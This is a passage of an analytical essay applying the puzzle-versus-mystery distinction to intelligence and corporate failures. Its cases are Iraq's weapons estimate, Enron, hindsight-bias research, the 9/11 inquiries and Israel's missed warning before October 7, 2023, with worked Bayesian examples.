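The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* quotes the agencies' "low confidence" about when Saddam would use the weapons, so they knew they could not predict his behaviour. Their worst mistake was about a present fact, whether he had the weapons, and they made it with high confidence. That mistake also affected the mystery of when he would use them, because any forecast assumed that he had them.

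Readers outside the government saw even less doubt. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opens by stating that Iraq "has continued" its programmes. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, which marks everything missing from the public version, shows that the classified text introduced this statement with "We judge that". The public version also omitted the admission about missing information. Congress voted to authorise the war about ten days after the estimate was finished.

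### What the searchers found

After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched for the weapons. Its first leader, David Kay, told senators in January 2004 that almost everyone had been wrong, himself included. In the group's main report, published that autumn, his successor, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year and given up its biological weapons programme by the mid-1990s. The group found some old chemical shells but no stockpile.

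Duelfer also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his programmes once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran, which he had fought for eight years in the 1980s. Saddam later told an FBI interviewer that he had been more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Treverton's question about local enemies was therefore a good one, though he asked it in 2007, when Duelfer's report had been public for more than two years. His word "boast" goes too far, because in December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had such weapons. But Saddam's behaviour left room for doubt, which may have been enough to worry Iran.

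Saddam Hussein also misled his own side. Some of his generals learned only in December 2002 that they would have no chemical weapons to fight with. If the CIA had recruited one of them in the summer of 2002, he might have reported in good faith that the weapons existed. The puzzle had an answer that someone could have stolen, but far fewer people knew it than an outsider would have guessed.

### How the inquiries explained the error

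In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a retired judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, takes the October estimate as the agencies' best assessment and examines how they reached it. When reporters asked how the agencies could have been so wrong, Silberman blamed old assumptions from the 1991 Gulf War and a shortage of new information, according to RFE/RL. The commission put much of the blame on analysis. Treverton and Gabbard quote its finding that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

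That finding complicates Treverton's suggestion, because the analysts already had a theory about Saddam's thinking. They believed he wanted these weapons and was hiding them, and they interpreted the aluminium tubes in light of that theory.

The theory was popular well beyond Washington. Aldrich (2005), in *Whitehall and the Iraq War*, describes analysts as almost ideologically convinced that every militarist dictator wants such weapons and is acquiring them. They hardly considered the possibility that Iraq had none. German intelligence also believed Iraq had the weapons, although the German government opposed the war. Pollack, in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, recalls that the agencies had convinced him and the rest of the Clinton administration that Saddam had rebuilt his programmes after UN inspectors left in 1998. The agencies held this belief before President Bush's officials took office,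 so political pressure from those officials cannot explain it.

Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991, and Aldrich points out that many of the same specialists were still at work in 2002 and did not want to be embarrassed again. Lord Butler's committee concluded in July 2004 that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced British assessments. It also found that several of Britain's human sources were unreliable or had passed on second- or third-hand information. Another British inquiry found that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes Britain's formal assessments, did not know what Iraq had produced or how much. Aldrich calls the result a "guestimate" and says the JIC had found it almost impossible over several decades to estimate chemical and biological weapons stocks accurately.

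Charles Wolf defended the estimate before most of these inquiries had begun. In *Looking Backward and Forward*, he argues that estimates are necessarily probabilistic, so an unexpected outcome does not show that an estimate was flawed. He is right, and his point is a useful caution against judging analysts by results alone. But it applies better to an estimate that gives odds than to one that asserts with high confidence that the weapons exist. Wolf also writes of estimates about what someone will find in the future, which makes a fact about Iraq in 2002 sound like a chance event that had yet to happen.

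### Would a better question have changed the answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the Iraq failure for the government and later made it a chapter of *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He rejects the usual account, in which analysts ignored plain evidence or gave in to political pressure. He agrees that they made significant errors, but thinks that avoiding those errors would have made their judgements less certain without leading them to "fundamentally different conclusions". He argues that at several points their mistaken conclusions made more sense of the information than the correct ones did.

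Jervis objects to treating a wrong answer as proof of bad thinking. Careful analysts can still be wrong when the evidence is poor and the other side is hiding things. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, argues that the real failure was the certainty of the estimate, which George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, summed up as a "slam dunk". On this reading, even Curveball's fabrications were not the root of the problem.

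Jervis's analysis implies that Treverton's suggestion would have helped analysts, but less than Treverton hoped. Saddam's fear of his neighbours gave him a reason to pretend to have chemical weapons and an equally good reason to have them, and he had used them against Iran in the 1980s. An analyst who considered that fear would have found it easier to imagine Saddam obstructing inspectors without having the weapons, but would have had no reason to think it unlikely that he had them.

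A short calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that an analyst looks at Iraq's record and puts the probability that it has the weapons at 0.85. She then considers Saddam's obstruction of inspectors. She thinks that he would obstruct them with probability 0.9 if he had weapons, but only 0.1 if he had none, since cooperation would get sanctions lifted. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, tells her to multiply her starting odds by the ratio of those two numbers:

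(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 51

Odds of 51 to 1 are a probability of about 98 percent. Now a colleague asks Treverton's question, and she accepts that an unarmed Saddam might obstruct inspectors in order to keep Iran guessing. She raises the 0.1 to 0.5:

(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.9 / 0.5) = 10.2

Her probability falls to about 91 percent. She still concludes that Iraq has the weapons, as Jervis would expect, but she now thinks she has about a 9 percent chance of being wrong, up from 2 percent.

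That difference could have mattered more a few months later. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and by March had found no chemical or biological stocks. Suppose they had a 0.3 chance of finding nothing if the weapons existed and were certain to find nothing if they didn't. The odds of 51 then fall to 15.3, a probability of 94 percent, but the odds of 10.2 fall to about 3.1, a probability of 75 percent, which few people would consider near certain.

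The result depends on the 0.3, and this is the step where the agencies' belief in Iraqi concealment misled them. An analyst who thinks that Saddam can hide almost anything might use 0.9 instead, and then even months of empty searches leave her about 90 percent sure that he has weapons. Jervis notes that merely knowing deception is possible reduces the value of accurate information. He also criticises analysts for holding beliefs that no evidence could disprove, and for not asking what they should expect to see if they were right. Butler's committee was surprised that nobody in Britain had re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003 as the inspectors kept finding nothing.

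Asking about Saddam's motives would probably have lowered the agencies' confidence in October, and the inspections could have lowered it much further by March. Neither step required treating the weapons as a mystery. Saddam's fear of Iran was a present fact, as the weapons would have been if they existed, and analysts could have used it as evidence about the puzzle. Calling the whole question a mystery might even have made things worse by suggesting that the inspectors' findings could not settle it.

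Jervis doubts that any estimate faithful to the available information, even a less certain one, would have changed the decision to go to war. He may be right about the president, but it is less clear that he is right about Congress and the allied governments, which had less reason to go to war if the weapons were only probable.

### Gladwell's case about Enron

Enron, the Houston energy company whose collapse Gladwell used to explain the distinction, went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2006 a jury convicted its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 24 years in prison, later reduced to 14 in 2013. The prosecutors argued that Enron had lied to investors about its finances. In Gladwell's terms, they treated the case as a puzzle, in which the public lacked information that the company held.

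Gladwell thought Enron was closer to a mystery than a puzzle, an argument Treverton summarises in his Smithsonian essay. About a year before the scandal broke, several financial analysts read the company's published accounts and saw that it had not yet received its celebrated profits. Enron's accounting method let it record the expected profit from a long energy contract soon after signing it, so the reported figure depended on prices years ahead. Its actual cash flow was close to zero. When the analysts asked about this, Enron flew its accounting team to Dallas to meet them, which a company trying to hide everything probably would not have done.

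Gladwell thought there was already too much to read for more disclosure to help. Enron had moved assets and debts into some three thousand "special purpose entities", companies set up for particular deals. Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007) quotes his estimate that the paperwork for each probably ran to more than a thousand pages. He wrote that publishing all three million pages would scarcely have helped investors.

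His last piece of evidence was a term project by six business students at Cornell University, who analysed Enron from public sources in the spring of 1998. They found that it was following a much riskier strategy than its competitors and saw signs that it might be manipulating its earnings. They recommended selling the shares, which were then at $48, and the university published their 23-page report on its website.

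### Overvaluation and fraud

*Enron and the curse of contrarianism* (Monck, 2007) reproduces what Joe Nocera, a business columnist at the New York Times, found when he looked up the students' report. The students did recommend selling, but mainly because they saw little room for the price to rise in the near term. They praised much of the business, were neutral on the shares over the long term and set a target price of $42, which is hard to reconcile with a suspicion of fraud.

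The warning about earnings came from the Beneish model, a formula that compares ratios in a company's accounts with the pattern typical of companies caught manipulating theirs. The model correctly flagged Enron, but the students looked further, explained the warning away and reported "no cause for concern".

They had a fair excuse, because fraud flags are hard to act on. Daniel Beneish, who developed the model, says on the website of Indiana University's Kelley School of Business that it detected Enron before the collapse. According to the same page, newer models catch nearly twice as many frauds but also flag many more honest companies, and auditors do not use them because they would have to investigate every company flagged. In 1998 Enron was one of many companies with suspicious accounts. The flag was a reason to look for more information, which was inside the company.

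This was Nocera's main objection. He agreed that Wall Street should have read Enron's filings more carefully. But many companies have weak cash flow and poor returns without being frauds, and *Malcolm Gladwell Takes a Hit* (Bradley, 2007) quotes his complaint that Gladwell had "conflated fraud with overvaluation". A careful reader could find signs that earnings were overstated, but could not discover that much of the company was a facade, because Enron hid the facts that would have shown it.

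Nocera's example was Enron's broadband business, which reported tens of millions of dollars in revenue but generated little cash. Skilling's staff wrote remarks about the unit's troubles into his script for a conference call with investors, but he left them out. Reading the accounts would not have revealed the omission. The trade magazine Accounting Today similarly noted that Enron never disclosed that many of its partnerships were illegally structured. Famous Trials, a website on the history of court cases, describes the special purpose entities as devices for hiding Enron's underperforming assets. If so, their number and complexity were part of the concealment, and Gladwell's three million pages are weak evidence that the company was open.

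Gladwell defended himself on his blog by asking whether anyone could explain in plain language which accounting rules, as they stood at the time, Skilling had broken badly enough to deserve 24 years. *Reacting to Gladwell's Enron article*, a post by a blogger who thought the conviction unjust, records the reply of John Hueston, one of the prosecutors. Hueston said that Skilling had told employees the "sour truth" about broadband and then reversed himself on a public call with analysts eight days later. He added that Skilling had condoned earnings manipulation by two senior colleagues, one of whom kept a tally sheet that included improper side deals.

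The blogger was not persuaded, arguing that the broadband case depended on four witnesses who had made plea deals, that trial documents showed real growth in the business, and that only Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, testified that Skilling knew of the side deals. Even if these objections are fair, they do not support Gladwell's classification, because what Skilling knew and what he told his staff were facts about the past, and both sides were arguing over the evidence for them.

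Hueston's tally sheet also answers the argument from the three million pages better than any general point about the quality of disclosure. Investors would have learned more from that one sheet, in the right hands, than from all the paperwork for three thousand entities. Gladwell had shown only that more paperwork would not help, and he concluded that Enron was a mystery, when it was a puzzle with a lot of irrelevant paperwork.

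Gladwell returned to the subject in February 2007 with *Enron and Newspapers*, which took up the argument of the law professor Jonathan Macey and others that Enron was a "receiver failure" as well as a "transmitter failure", meaning that the company sent misleading signals and the people whose job was to interpret them did not do it. Newspapers were the exception, since the Wall Street Journal had done much to break the story. Gladwell suggested that underpaid generalists with no money at stake might be better at such mysteries than well-paid analysts. This position is more modest than the one Nocera attacked, because it accepts that the signals were misleading.

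Even skilled readers had trouble with Enron's disclosures, however. A discussion at Econlib (2007) includes an account by an investor who repeatedly read Enron's footnotes on deals with related parties but could not work out how the deals affected the company. The footnotes were public, so in one sense nothing was hidden. But if a professional who was already suspicious could not understand them, a clearer footnote would have helped him a lot, whether or not a longer one would have.

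### Before and after the collapse

Enron also raised real mysteries. One was whether its long contracts would earn the profits it had already recorded. That depended on future energy prices, which nobody could know, and an honest company using the same accounting would have faced the same uncertainty. Another was when Enron would collapse. One commenter at Econlib pointed out that an investor can sensibly buy shares in a company they know has no workable business, if others are likely to push the price up. Betting against the shares is dangerous because nobody can tell when the scheme will fail. Anyone who acted on the Cornell students' advice in 1998 by betting against Enron would have seen the share price almost double over the next two years.

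Treverton writes that Enron "became a puzzle" once it had collapsed, at which point the prosecutors' approach worked. This is true of some questions about the company. The question of whether Enron would survive had no answer in 2000, but the answer was public by the end of 2001. The side deals, however, had been a puzzle since the day the executives made them. The collapse made this very hard puzzle much easier to solve, because it gave investigators the power to demand documents and gave Enron's managers a reason to testify against one another.

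The difference affects how one thinks the fraud could have been prevented. Treverton says that the puzzle-solvers succeeded because they punished the crime, or that the mystery-framers failed because they did not prevent it. He leaves out the possibility that somebody could have solved the puzzle earlier. Enron's auditors, Arthur Andersen, could see much more of the company's books than any outside analyst. Even an analyst who understood perfectly where energy prices might go would not have known about the tally sheet.

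Iraq's nuclear programme shows how a small change in a question's wording or date can change whether it is a puzzle or a mystery. In October 2002, "Does Iraq have a nuclear weapon?" was a puzzle, and the agencies answered it correctly. "Will Iraq have one by 2010?" was a mystery because the answer depended on sanctions, inspections and Saddam's choices. By 2010, the answer was known to be no. What Iraq would have done without the invasion is still unknown, and Iraqi documents cannot settle it.

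## Why inquiries after a disaster find a solvable puzzle

In the summer of 2001, American counterterrorism officials faced the broad question of who might attack the United States, where, and how. Part of it was a puzzle, because the September 11 hijackers already had a plan. Much of the rest was a mystery, because other groups had not yet decided what to do. After the attacks, investigators asked a much narrower question, why nobody had stopped the nineteen hijackers, which they could answer from documents, dates and names.

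Nearly every post-mortem narrows the question in this way, which can make a mystery look like a puzzle and a very hard puzzle look easy.

### How investigators end up with one picture

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called a clue to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading information around it noise. In the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers intercepted a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. In hindsight, the message looks like preparation for an air raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, including Manila and Panama, and many other signals pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia, which Japan was also preparing.

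An investigator who opens the files after the attack on Pearl Harbor already knows which question mattered, so she looks for reports about Pearl Harbor. She properly leaves out the ones about Panama because they do not help explain what happened. It is easy to forget that the few reports she keeps fit together because she selected them that way. It is unfair of her to then ask why the officers of 1941 missed the obvious, since they had all the other reports as well and no way of knowing which ones to set aside.

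### Hindsight in the laboratory

Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who tested her observation in experiments for his doctoral dissertation. In *Hindsight bias*, part of his collected papers, he recalls how she analyzed the blame placed on Admiral Kimmel, the navy's commander at Pearl Harbor, for missing signals buried in noise.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports three experiments. In the first, Israeli students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group saw four possible outcomes without being told which had occurred. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that said which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false ending. Everyone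 then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average probability from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

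Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The difference was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. This is a problem for inquiries because they mostly investigate surprises.

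The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought were relevant. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who knew no outcome gave it 4.3, those who believed that the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. Wohlstetter's investigator also uses the outcome to judge relevance when she sorts her papers, but the students did so without noticing.

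In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points too high. A commission of inquiry has the same task as the students in the third experiment, since it must judge what officials could have seen at the time.

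Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The bias may therefore be weak when people read a few sentences about a forgotten war. But Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, reports that researchers have also found it in many real settings, though he founded the field he is reviewing. He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so a commission that knows about it is not protected from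 it.

Some of what people take from an outcome is real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people who learned the correct values misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth, but also got better at estimating new items. Similarly, an investigator may be right that agents should take reports about flight schools seriously from now on, but wrong that an agent in July 2001 should have known to do so.

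Fischhoff and Paul Slovic tested in 1977 whether imagining the other outcome would reduce the bias. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes the study. Everyone read the design of a scientific experiment, and some people also learned its result. Those who knew the result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated, than those who had considered it only as a possibility. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked the informed group to explain how the opposite result could have happened, the bias shrank but did not disappear. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of the basic effect, with 608 participants.

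Munnich and colleagues ran a similar study with 112 online workers and 166 students and found little hindsight bias. All the participants had to explain an alternative outcome before giving their ratings. The researchers suspect that this removed the bias, but they cannot be sure because they had no comparison group that skipped the explanation. They also cite an experiment on the Gurkha war in which people who gave two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to see it as more likely. People who had to give ten saw it as less likely, apparently because they found it hard to think of that many.

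An inquiry's staff usually do the opposite and spend their time explaining in great detail why the disaster happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, warn that the bias leads people to settle on a single cause and neglect other reasonable explanations.

### Bad luck and bad decisions

A related error affects how people judge decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8 percent of patients but would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had made the same choice on the same information.

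Hindsight bias cannot easily explain this, because the students knew the odds. Baron and Hershey showed this more cleanly with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could suspect the gambler of knowing something extra. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his thinking 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In the medical experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, yet those seven had rated decisions lower when they ended badly. Twenty students is a very small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports that a replication with 692 people found the same effect.

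Baron and Hershey think that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. If a space shuttle explodes and nobody knows yet what its managers knew, it is reasonable to suspect that they decided badly, and a commission may start from that suspicion. But once its members have read everything that the managers had read, the disaster itself gives them no further reason to think worse of the decision.

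### One real plot among 5,000 leads

A made-up example shows how different the same evidence looks before and after an attack. An agency has 5,000 leads, and exactly one of them concerns a real plot. It has also found a good warning sign, which is present in 90 percent of real plots and only 2 percent of innocent leads. About 100 innocent leads will show the sign (0.02 × 4,999), and the real one has a 0.9 chance of showing it. The chance that a flagged lead is real is therefore

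0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02 × 4,999) ≈ 0.009

or just under 1 percent.

After the attack, investigators open the file on the real plot and find the sign. They know that 90 percent of real plots have it, so they wonder how anyone could have overlooked it. But the agent who had the file needed to know how likely a plot was given the sign, and that chance was about 1 percent.

Inquiries seldom examine the other hundred files, because nothing happened in those cases. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions to study decisions that turned out well. An inquiry that read only the file on the real plot could not learn that the sign was usually a false alarm.

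The example does not completely excuse the agency. The sign has reduced 5,000 leads to about 101, and an agency that checks all of those has a 90 percent chance of finding the plot. Checking them would be well worth it if it took a few phone calls about each suspect, but not if it meant arresting a hundred innocent people.

More signs help a great deal if they concern the same lead. Each sign of this quality multiplies the odds by 45 (0.9 / 0.02). If the signs are independent of one another, a lead that shows two of them has a 29 percent chance of being real, and one that shows three has a 95 percent chance. This is why it helps to "connect the dots", as Americans came to say their agencies had failed to do before September 11. But it is hard to know which dots to connect when they arrive in separate files about different people. 5,000 leads can be paired in about 12.5 million ways, and an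 investigator who works backwards from the attack has to look at only one of those pairs.

### What the 9/11 Commission found

The members of the 9/11 Commission knew about the danger of hindsight. In their July 2004 report, they wrote that they had "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight" and quoted Wohlstetter on how clear a signal looks after the event. The same chapter lists ten missed opportunities from January 2000 to August 2001.

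Most of the ten concern two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000, the CIA followed a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur and learned that Mihdhar, who was there, had an American visa. In March it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not ask the State Department to put the two men on its watch list until late August 2001, when both were already in the United States.

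Two warnings came from FBI agents in the summer of 2001. In July, an agent in Phoenix reported that several men of interest to the FBI were at flight schools in Arizona. The agent suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to such schools and proposed checking schools across the country. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had been learning to fly a jumbo jet on a simulator although he had little flying experience. They wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought they did not have enough evidence for a warrant.

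The Commission was more careful with this material than its reputation suggests. It did not believe acting on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, though the memo might have led headquarters to take Moussaoui more seriously. Petersen (2017), in *The Rest of the Story*, notes that "intelligence failure" and "a failure to connect the dots" do not appear in the Commission's report. The word "dots" appears once, on page 408, in a passage about the need to integrate analysis. According to Petersen, the Commission found it unlikely that watch-listing the two men would by itself have prevented the attacks. It named three root causes: too little money for intelligence after the Cold War, too little urgency about terrorism throughout the government, and poor communication within and between agencies.

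Petersen spent more than 35 years in intelligence and is a friend of Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, so he has reasons to prefer a reading that spreads the blame. But he is right about the text. The idea that the agencies had all the pieces of a simple picture came more from the public debate than from the Commission.

### Posner and Gladwell

Richard Posner, a federal judge, attacked the 9/11 Commission's report in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). His main complaint, in Petersen's summary, is that the Commission's story does not support its conclusions, because it describes people who managed information badly and then recommends reorganising the government. Posner also disputed the charge that the agencies had lacked imagination. Before 2001, he wrote, the idea of terrorists learning to fly airliners into buildings was so grotesque and unprecedented that anyone proposing costly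 measures against it would have seemed insane. The last successful hijacking of an American airliner had been in 1986.

Posner doubts that any government can reliably prevent surprise attacks. The attacker is usually weak and therefore unlikely to succeed, so the victim reasonably worries about other threats. A defender who prepares for every unlikely attack will run out of money. Posner accepts that defenders can stop or deter some of these attacks and limit the damage from others.

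But he goes too far about imagination. The Commission reports that a supervisor in Minneapolis, arguing with headquarters about Moussaoui, said he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. At least one official had therefore imagined such an attack, and he was asking for a search warrant, a modest measure.

Malcolm Gladwell had dissented earlier, in a March 2003 New Yorker article called "Connecting the Dots". It replied to the congressional inquiry into the attacks, and particularly to Senator Richard Shelby, who had accused the agencies of failing to connect the dots. Gladwell used Fischhoff's experiments to argue that the pattern was clear only in retrospect. He noted that the FBI's counterterrorism division had 68,000 outstanding leads dating back to 1995, and he guessed that at most a few hundred were useful. With that many leads, the warning sign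 in the example above would wrongly flag about 1,360.

Gladwell's argument works well for the Phoenix memo, which named none of the hijackers and asked for a lot of work based on a hunch. It works less well for Moussaoui, because the agents already suspected him and so did not need to find him among 68,000 leads. They were asking to search one computer. The Commission thought that publicity about his arrest might have derailed the plot.

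The difficulty of separating signals from noise doesn't explain the watch-list failure at all. The CIA already knew Mihdhar and Hazmi by name, had connected them with al-Qaeda, and knew that one had a visa and the other had travelled to California. Nobody had to guess what they were planning, since a watch list exists for people whose plans are unknown. Whether the two men were in the United States was a puzzle, and an easy one by intelligence standards, because for some of the period they were living in San Diego under their own names.

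Treverton himself seems to accept this. He calls the plot a mystery in his Smithsonian essay, but in the preface to their RAND report, he and Gabbard write that the September 11 post-mortems focused "properly" on relations between the CIA and the FBI and on how the FBI did its work. They would have little reason to approve of that focus if they thought no one could have found the hijackers.

It is harder to say how much finding the two men would have achieved. Tenet considered this question in his memoirs, which Petersen quotes. He imagined that officials had watch-listed the two men, searched Moussaoui's belongings and shared the reports about flight schools, and he concluded that this would have delayed the attack but not prevented it. Al-Qaeda would have replaced the two men, as it had already replaced a man who could not get a visa. Tenet had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and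 a delay could have given investigators time to learn more. The missed watch-listing was a puzzle with a definite answer, but a commission could not establish whether solving it would have saved anyone, because that depends on choices nobody ever had to make.

### Why commissions look for something to repair

The purpose of a commission explains part of the pattern that psychology does not. A government sets one up to find out who was responsible and what to change, so a finding that nobody could have known would look like a failure to do the job. A finding that information was missing suits that purpose much better. If the CIA did not tell the FBI about a visa, the commission can recommend a shared database, and a year later Congress can check whether it exists. It is much less clear what to recommend when experienced people read the right reports and drew the wrong conclusion.

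The membership of commissions has a similar effect. Petersen writes that lawyers, politicians and bureaucrats will always lean towards "structure, procedure, training, and tools". He is referring to the Silberman–Robb commission on Iraq's weapons, but the 9/11 Commission made similar recommendations, including a national counterterrorism centre and a new national intelligence director to unify the agencies. Posner argued that the commissioners' wish for a unanimous report also mattered, because they had to divide the blame about equally between the Clinton and Bush administrations, which is easier to do with a fault in the system than with a particular person's mistake.

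Posner noticed that inquiries in different countries recommend different structures for intelligence services, though they ought to recommend similar ones if structure determined whether a service was surprised. After the surprise attack on Israel that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973, the Agranat Commission recommended less centralisation and more competition between agencies, while the American commission recommended more centralisation after September 11. Posner suspected that, within a broad range, a service's organisation makes little difference to its performance. Two inquiries cannot prove that, since Israel may have been too centralised and the United States not centralised enough, but they do suggest that a commission tends to recommend whatever its country lacked at the time.

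Intelligence agencies have a motive for the opposite error, because they can defend themselves by blaming hindsight bias. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* complains that critics exaggerate how well they would have done in the analysts' place. But the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) published a more balanced account, in which outsiders undervalue analysts' work and analysts overrate it. An analyst who remembers being fairly sure that an event would happen may be as mistaken as a senator who says it was obvious.

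### Missed threats and false alarms

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes what happens to an agency that goes through several inquiries. Critics blamed American intelligence for failing to connect the dots before September 11, then for connecting too many in Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". After a missed attack, an agency becomes quicker to raise the alarm. It then gets a reputation for crying wolf, becomes more cautious about raising alarms, and eventually misses something again.

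Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a threat from a non-threat from how much evidence they require before raising the alarm. They imagine two forecasters who are equally good at telling unstable regimes from stable ones, but whose records look very different because one hates false alarms and the other hates misses.

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) sums up the usual instruction to agencies as "don't make the last mistake". The example with 5,000 leads shows what happens if an agency changes only its threshold. Suppose an inquiry condemns the agency for missing a plot, and the agency responds by accepting weaker evidence, until its warning sign catches 98 percent of real plots instead of 90. If the evidence follows the bell curves that the theory usually assumes, the false alarm rate rises from 2 to 10 percent.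 The agency now flags about 500 innocent leads instead of 100, and its analysts are no better at recognising a plot. That might still be a sensible trade, given the harm an attack does, but somebody should decide on it openly.

Later events can change how people judge a structural reform. After September 11, the agencies were widely urged to share more, and critics faulted the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a network the departments used to exchange secret files. In 2010 Private Manning, a soldier in Iraq, copied thousands of documents from that network and gave them to WikiLeaks, and the CIA's decision then looked wise.

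Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to score their forecasts, so that critics can judge the agencies on hundreds of cases instead of the latest disaster. They admit that nobody knew how accurate the agencies were or how much they could improve, and that the curves in their article were speculative. Their proposal would weaken the effect of hindsight, because a written probability does not change after the event. It would help less in a case like the watch list, where officials failed to pass on a name.

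### The plan that Israel already had

On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Eight weeks later, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times that Israeli intelligence had obtained the plan of attack more than a year in advance. The document was about 40 pages long, and the Israelis had code-named it Jericho Wall. It gave no date for the attack, but it described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on paragliders, motorcycles and foot.

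In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, warned that Hamas had just held an exercise that closely followed the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The analyst replied that it was a plan to start a war.

The army published its own investigations in February 2025. It found that its intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war, and had treated the plan as something Hamas might wish for but could not carry out. The night before the attack, they noticed several warning signs, including Israeli SIM cards that Hamas fighters had switched on, and found harmless explanations for them. A few days after the army published its findings, Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, reported that it too had received versions of the plan, in 2018 and 2022, and had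 not treated it as a threat to prepare for. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman judged several of the army's investigations inadequate, and the chief of staff ordered a further inquiry into how the army had handled the plan.

The case fits poorly with the idea that warning is a search for missing pieces. Israel had solved the puzzle of what Hamas planned. The July exercise gave it good evidence on a second puzzle, whether Hamas had the men and training to carry out the plan, and the analyst had even connected the exercise to the plan. The one important fact Israel lacked was whether and when Hamas's leaders had decided to go ahead, but it could have put more soldiers on the border without knowing that.

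This case is also hard to explain as hindsight. The analyst wrote her warning three months before the attack, so investigators did not invent the connection afterwards. Nor was she asking her superiors to pick out one lead among thousands, because the document described an attack by Israel's nearest enemy on a border that the army guarded every day.

Hindsight may still make the colonel look more foolish than he was. Armed groups often write and rehearse ambitious plans that they never carry out, and Israel had held some version of this plan for years without an attack. To judge him fairly, an inquiry would need to count the plans and exercises that looked as serious but led to nothing, and the warnings that officers had been right to dismiss. Even if few such plans led to attacks, he might still be at fault, because a 5 percent chance of an invasion is worth preparing for.

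The Israeli investigators blamed a false belief about what Hamas wanted, not a failure to pass on a crucial document. This shows that an inquiry can find a failure of judgement when the evidence supports little else. The Agranat Commission had reached much the same conclusion about 1973, when Israeli intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft. Military intelligence responded by setting up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view, and that unit still existed when Hamas attacked in October 2023.

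## Whether a mystery can be given a probability

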